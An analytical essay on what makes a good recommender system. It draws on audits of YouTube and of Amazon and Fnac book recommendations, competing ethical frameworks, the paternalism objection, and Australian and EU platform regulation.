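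Having no viewing history can also be an advantage, because it isolates what the system recommends before it has any data about the viewer. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, bots opened a random news video and let autoplay choose the next four, collecting about 1.31 million recommendations in total.

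YouTube favoured creators native to the platform over established journalism, and gave politicians of the far left and far right disproportionate visibility. Television channels kept some advantage, while press and radio did badly. News organisations were prominent in the 2020 coronavirus results, but this evidently did not extend to all news. The two studies cover different countries, subjects and parts of YouTube, though, so they don't show that the company changed its approach.

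Bots are a substitute for people. Before Germany's 2017 election, the Datenspende project instead recruited 4,500 volunteers, whose browsers recorded the results Google gave them when they searched for parties and candidates. Rieder and Hofmann consider this kind of study the most promising form of scraping, but it raises privacy problems that bots avoid.

### Anti-feminist bestsellers in women's studies

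Amazon is the largest bookseller in the United States, according to Muenchrath, who has written about how its algorithms recommend books. Researchers have studied its bookstore less than YouTube. ISD's *Recommended Reading* (2021), an early exception, is a briefing on conspiracy theories and extremist literature by an organisation that studies extremism.

Bartolo was interested in books that are contentious without being extremist. She told the symposium in October 2021 that the top bestseller in Amazon's women's studies history category had for months been *Facts Don't Care About Your Feelings* by Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator she called anti-feminist. Its sequel was second. When she clicked on either book, Amazon suggested more by Shapiro and by writers she considered similarly problematic.

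She gave these as observations from research in progress, without counts, and they involve three mechanisms. The bestseller ranking reflects sales, and the related titles come from the recommender. The third is classification, since Shapiro could top this list only because a person or software had put his book under women's studies. Parnell (2021), in *Independent Authors’ Dependence on Big Tech*, reports that Amazon's system tends to place books by Black authors in categories defined by race, whatever categories independent authors have chosen. If the main problem is classification, Amazon could move Shapiro's book to politics without changing its recommender, but that wouldn't help a reader who has already opened the book's page.

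In January 2024, Paul Bouchaud and Raziye Buse Çetin described a larger audit of those related-book suggestions in Tech Policy Press. It covered 48,636 books on Amazon's French site and 25,103 at Fnac, the largest French bookstore, as a visitor without an account or browsing history would find them. Most were non-fiction on social issues. The books formed tight clusters, with recommendations leading mainly to other books in the same cluster. Leaving a cluster through recommendations alone took an average of 24.9 clicks on Amazon and 20 on Fnac. The median was 11 on both sites, so a minority of much longer journeys raised the averages. Real customers can leave faster by typing a new search.

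The auditors accept that a gardener may welcome recommendations for more gardening books. They object to a cluster of 1,776 books on Amazon that mixed climate denial, conspiracy theories, Covid-19 and conservative views on gender. A reader who opened a book denying climate change also got suggestions for anti-vaccine books. Customer reviews indicated that the same people tended to buy both, which is enough for collaborative filtering to connect them. Fnac had a similar cluster of 1,244 books, which made up a larger share of its sample than Amazon's cluster did, so collaborative filtering is probably a bigger cause than anything peculiar to Amazon.

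Putting conservative views on gender in the same cluster as vaccine conspiracies is debatable. A bookshop that treated both alike would ignore the differences between subjects that the YouTube study emphasised.

Deferring to customers also has problems. In autumn 2023, two research groups, AI Forensics and CheckFirst, searched Amazon in France and Belgium for "COVID" and "IPCC", the United Nations climate panel, and found many misleading books. When they sorted the results by average customer rating instead of Amazon's ranking, they found even more books that were scientifically inaccurate.

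## How her view compares with other accounts of good recommendation

The customers who gave those misleading books high ratings presumably liked them, and a bookseller who cared only about satisfying buyers could consider that enough. Bartolo asks for more, as do several groups of scholars who have tried to define a good recommendation. They disagree about whose interests matter, who should weigh them and what to measure.

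### Adding up everyone's interests

Bartolo's term "social externalities" comes from Silvia Milano, who worked on the subject with the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi. Their review of 37 works, *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, found that most looked at ethical problems from the position of the person receiving the recommendation. Their second article, *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, counts society as a fourth stakeholder, alongside users, providers and the platform. Society is harmed, for example, when a recommended route becomes popular and damages a wildlife reserve, or when vaccine misinformation spreads and lowers herd immunity.

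On this approach, a good recommendation serves all four groups well. Designers have to state and justify whom they include, and say how they measure each group's interests. Milano and colleagues offer no formula for the trade-offs and admit that they are hard to define, since a viewer's enjoyment and an artist's income have no common unit. But the trade-offs exist even when designers ignore them. For example, online shops often boost unpopular products to clear their catalogues. If engineers treat that as a "bias" added to the system, the shop's interest still affects the ranking, but less openly.

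This helps Bartolo less than one might expect. The second article considers only utility, roughly how well off people are, because designers find consequences easier to build into a system. Milano and her co-authors say they aren't endorsing consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Their earlier review also had a category for rights, where they put unfair recommendations.

The difference matters on Twitch. Suppose that featuring more unfamiliar women streamers on the home page would make a million viewers each enjoy the site very slightly less, but would benefit a few thousand of the women a good deal. If the platform adds up utility, a large enough audience can always outweigh the streamers. Someone who thinks the women are entitled to a fair share of exposure would reject that result however many viewers there were. Bartolo's appeal to social justice fits the second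 view better.

### Asking people what they value

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) begin with values, which they define as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". For them, a good recommender enacts the values of the individuals and societies it serves. The 21 authors came from universities, companies such as Meta and Spotify, and other organisations including the BBC. They included Natali Helberger, from whom Bartolo took the idea of diversity with a mission.

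Stray and colleagues built their list of values by merging four existing compilations and adding ideas from elsewhere, such as the feminist ethic of care. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes companies and campaign groups, then rated how important each value was for a particular type of recommender and discussed the list at a workshop. For an actual product, Stray and colleagues want designers to consult the people affected, including those who don't use it, through surveys, interviews or organised deliberation. Each value has its own example indicators, so there is no single score for a good recommendation.

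They also explain that a list of harms would not be enough, because a news recommender that avoids every falsehood still has to choose among true stories. For the same reason, Bartolo's account needs positive goals as well as externalities to avoid.

Consulting people could give her goals legitimacy, but those people may not give the answer she wants. Values such as free expression and safety conflict, and listing them doesn't settle which should take priority. Stray and colleagues report that social progress, among other societal values, did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in their survey or reading. But their list did include fairness, and a survey of forty people from interested organisations is weak evidence of what the public values.

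### A culture people have in common

The account closest to Bartolo's comes from public service media, the tradition of non-profit broadcasters such as the BBC. In *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022) share her interest in culture and want recommenders to help counteract racism, sexism and the neglect of non-Western work. For them, a good system gives a whole population some shared experience of diverse culture. They connect this with "cultural citizenship", which includes people's right to see their own group represented with dignity.

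Experts in the relevant field choose which categories to promote, for example films by female directors. Ferraro and colleagues then measure commonality, the probability that every user becomes familiar with the category. They first estimate each user's familiarity from the ranked list:

familiarity = sum over all ranks of (chance the user stops at that rank × share of the category's items listed by then)

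If a catalogue has 20 films by women and a user stops browsing after five of them have appeared, that share is 0.25. The formula averages over all the places where the user might stop. Multiplying the results for all users gives the system's commonality for that category:

commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × …

An invented example with four users shows what the multiplication does.

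| System | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Average | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

System A produces more familiarity in total, but system B scores nearly twice as high because it leaves nobody out. Exposure fairness can fail to capture this difference. If Twitch recommended women only to viewers who already watched women, women's share of attention might rise a great deal while other viewers continued to see men. Bartolo's worry about homogeneous gaming spaces also concerns those other viewers, so she arguably needs something like commonality as well as a count of exposure.

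Ferraro and colleagues tested commonality on about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 users. They ranked more than twenty recommendation algorithms by commonality and by existing measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau between commonality and NDCG, the accuracy score, was −0.45, so the more accurate algorithm did worse on commonality in about 72 percent of pairs. Commonality's correlations with two standard diversity measures were similarly negative, largely because those measures also reward a fit with the user's tastes. The tests showed no evidence of a correlation with two fairness measures.

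A company that picks the most accurate of these algorithms will therefore tend to sacrifice commonality. The experiment doesn't show how large the sacrifice has to be, because it compared only existing algorithms, and one designed for both accuracy and commonality might do better.

The measure also has an awkward scale. Even if each of the 6,040 users had a familiarity of 0.99, an excellent result, the product would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. A platform can use the score to rank systems, but not to judge whether it has done enough. A single user with a familiarity of zero also reduces the whole score to zero.

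Bartolo would also have to decide who appoints the experts. Unlike a public broadcaster, Amazon has no public mandate and no similar obligation to explain itself, so its customers might reasonably ask why experts it appoints should decide what they ought to have in common.

### What users would want on reflection

*Better Feeds*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in March 2025 and written by a working group of researchers, technologists and policy specialists, also puts the user at the centre but treats clicks as an unreliable guide to what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) had already argued, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, that platforms make a basic mistake when they infer what people want from how people behave. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) calls this "the potato chip problem". Someone may finish a packet of chips and wish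 they had never opened it, but a shop that looked only at the empty packet would offer them another.

The working group wants platforms to aim for long-term user value instead. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) defines this as outcomes that match users' "deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations". Users decide what those are by stating preferences, answering surveys or choosing between recommenders. The institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that small groups could also deliberate at length about what the system should aim for, and platforms could apply the results to everyone. If many users regret their time on a platform or report losing self-control, its design has probably failed them.

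To test whether changes help, a platform would exempt some users from new designs for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. This should reveal problems that a short test would miss, such as a change that raises clicks in the first week but leaves people less satisfied by the end of the year. The working group wants platforms to publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them.

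The case against engagement can be overstated. Jonathan Stray, lead author of the paper on human values, points out in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. But we can't learn from their loyalty, or even their considered judgement, how recommendations affect anyone else. A man who buys anti-feminist books, admires them and never regrets reading them has received long-term value, even if his female colleagues are harmed as a result.

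*Better Feeds* does consider some effects beyond those on the user. It mentions societal benefits, and its additional guidance for jurisdictions outside the United States would have platforms measure and disclose total harms to at-risk populations. That would cover some externalities, but it isn't part of the core proposals, and measuring harm doesn't settle how to distribute attention among people who make things.

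### Does satisfying preferences justify recommenders?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question an assumption behind most recommender research, that a system makes users better off by estimating what they prefer and recommending items accordingly. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it loosely invokes old economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

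Milano and colleagues had raised related difficulties. People's preferences can be inconsistent or misinformed, and they depend on how the options are presented. A recommender can also help create the preference it later satisfies. Sometimes the preferences don't belong to any one person, as when a family shares a Netflix account and the system blends their tastes.

This helps Bartolo answer a possible objection, that she would sacrifice something definite, users' satisfaction, for something contested, her idea of social justice. If purchases and viewing time are poor evidence that people are better off, the sacrifice is less certain than it appears.

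But Khosrowi and Beck propose a research programme to give recommenders better foundations in a theory of welfare. Their argument does not replace preference satisfaction with social justice. An engineer could accept all their criticisms and respond by measuring users' welfare more carefully, without considering the women who stream on Twitch.

The criticism also applies to externalities. To say that a book's buyer harms his colleagues, we need an account of what makes them worse off, and if satisfied preferences are a bad guide to his welfare, they are a bad guide to theirs. Bartolo could avoid this problem by saying that contempt wrongs a woman whether or not it lowers her welfare, and that streamers have a claim to fair treatment. Her view would then rest on justice, and she would have to defend it on those grounds. The idea of cultural citizenship is one possible basis, though it comes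 from thinking about democratic institutions and would need adapting to a shop.

### The charge of paternalism

Bartolo's guiding question is what it would mean for platforms to "nudge responsibly". A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the term, arranges options to make people more likely to pick a particular one while leaving them free to pick another. Its defenders say it can help people choose what they would prefer if they had the facts right. Critics call this paternalistic and doubt that everyone has a consistent set of true preferences for the nudger to discover. Milano and colleagues think such preferences are especially hard to identify on platforms with vast numbers of options. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders influence who people are as well as what they do, so more may be at stake than a single purchase.

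Much of what Bartolo wants isn't strictly paternalism, because a paternalist interferes with someone for that person's own good. If Amazon steered a customer away from Shapiro to protect women, it would be acting for other people's good, and the customer could complain that the shop was using him for a political purpose he had never agreed to. But preventing harm to others is a more widely accepted reason to interfere with someone than improving his own life. This reason is strongest where the harm is serious and well established, which is hard to show for a conservative bestseller.

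One reply is that platforms cannot avoid steering. As Milano and colleagues write, "Any recommendation is a nudging, and any nudging embeds values." But it doesn't follow that every kind of steering is equally acceptable. A list based on a reader's own purchases at least has some connection with his choices, even if it is a poor guide to his welfare.

Platforms could also tell people how they are steering them. A bookshop might label a panel "other views on feminism" and explain why it is there, so that readers could decide whether to use it. Milano and colleagues favour explanations for this reason, but note that explanations can influence choices too. Telling shoppers that an item is popular may make them want it more, which makes it even more popular.

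Letting users control the recommender seems to answer the charge of paternalism more directly. Users know things about their own aims that no platform does, and a choice between systems would limit the influence of any one company's values. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, gives some reason to think the choice of system matters. He elicited people's preferences, then had them make choices with the help of personalised algorithms. People chose options of higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests.

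Controls can work poorly in practice, though. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls them notoriously difficult to use. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls could make users more satisfied, while other users failed to notice large effects from controls that worked. Controls also make users responsible for protecting themselves, which leaves people with less expertise less protected. And a person who filters out a distressing subject reveals to the platform that it distresses them.

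Respecting a stated choice can also seem wrong. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder should refuse to show them the dieting videos they want, if research indicates that watching them leads to bad outcomes. Many people would say it should, though few would want Amazon to treat a taste for conservative politics the same way.

For Bartolo's purposes, the main problem with user choice is that it gives users no reason to reduce harm to others. A man who enjoys anti-feminist books has no reason to switch to a system that recommends fewer of them. A platform could therefore adopt her standards as the default and let users who object switch to something else. The default would still change what everyone else saw. This seems the most defensible way to nudge people on a contested subject, provided that switching is easy and the platform explains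 what the default is for.

### What regulators ask of platforms

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, took up some of these questions in its position statement *Recommender systems and algorithms* (2022). The Commissioner thanks eight experts by name, including Bartolo and her YouTube co-authors Burgess and Matamoros-Fernández. It does not attribute particular ideas to them, but several resemble hers. The Commissioner asked companies to audit their systems continually and to explain the systems' goals and outcomes instead of simply opening up the code. It also suggested ranking for diversity or authority as well as engagement, with public scrutiny of how companies define these. It warned that user controls would do less to reduce societal harms than individual ones.

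The eSafety Commissioner's updated paper, *Recommender Systems* (2026), cites Bartolo and Matamoros-Fernández on cumulative harm, in which posts that might be harmless on their own hurt a person through repetition. This idea is narrower than Bartolo's point about gaming, which also concerns people other than the viewer.

Australia's rules have become more specific since 2022, when the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations did not mention recommenders. One of the expectations now does. The official guidance gives opt-outs and attention to diversity as examples of reasonable steps, and the regulator can require platforms to report on what they have done. The mandatory codes are narrower and mainly cover the most seriously harmful material and content unsuitable for children. As of May 2026, the government had also committed to a legal duty of care for platforms but had not yet introduced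 it.

Most of this does not address Bartolo's own cases. The 2026 paper is mainly about social media, so a bookshop is at the edge of its scope. The 2022 statement did note that recommenders are less likely to promote creators from minority groups, but listed this among issues that are mainly the responsibility of other bodies.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, goes further. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders and any options users have for changing them. In April 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that none of these disclosures described all the relevant data or how the company judged the system's success. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That protects privacy and choice but does little about externalities.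 For example, Amazon would show the same sales ranking that Shapiro topped to a customer it knew nothing about.

Articles 34 and 35 come closer to her concerns. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommenders, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include discrimination, gender-based violence and harm to public health, so they can affect people who don't use the platforms. Independent auditors check compliance, and approved researchers can request data, which would help with the kind of long-term observation Bartolo favours. The European Commission designated the first group of very large services in April 2023, including Amazon's store and YouTube but not Twitch.

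The Act leaves even the largest platforms much of the choice of remedy. Amazon has to consider whether its recommendations contribute to discrimination, but the Act doesn't specify what it should suggest beside an anti-feminist bestseller, or entitle a woman with a small channel to a place on anyone's home page.
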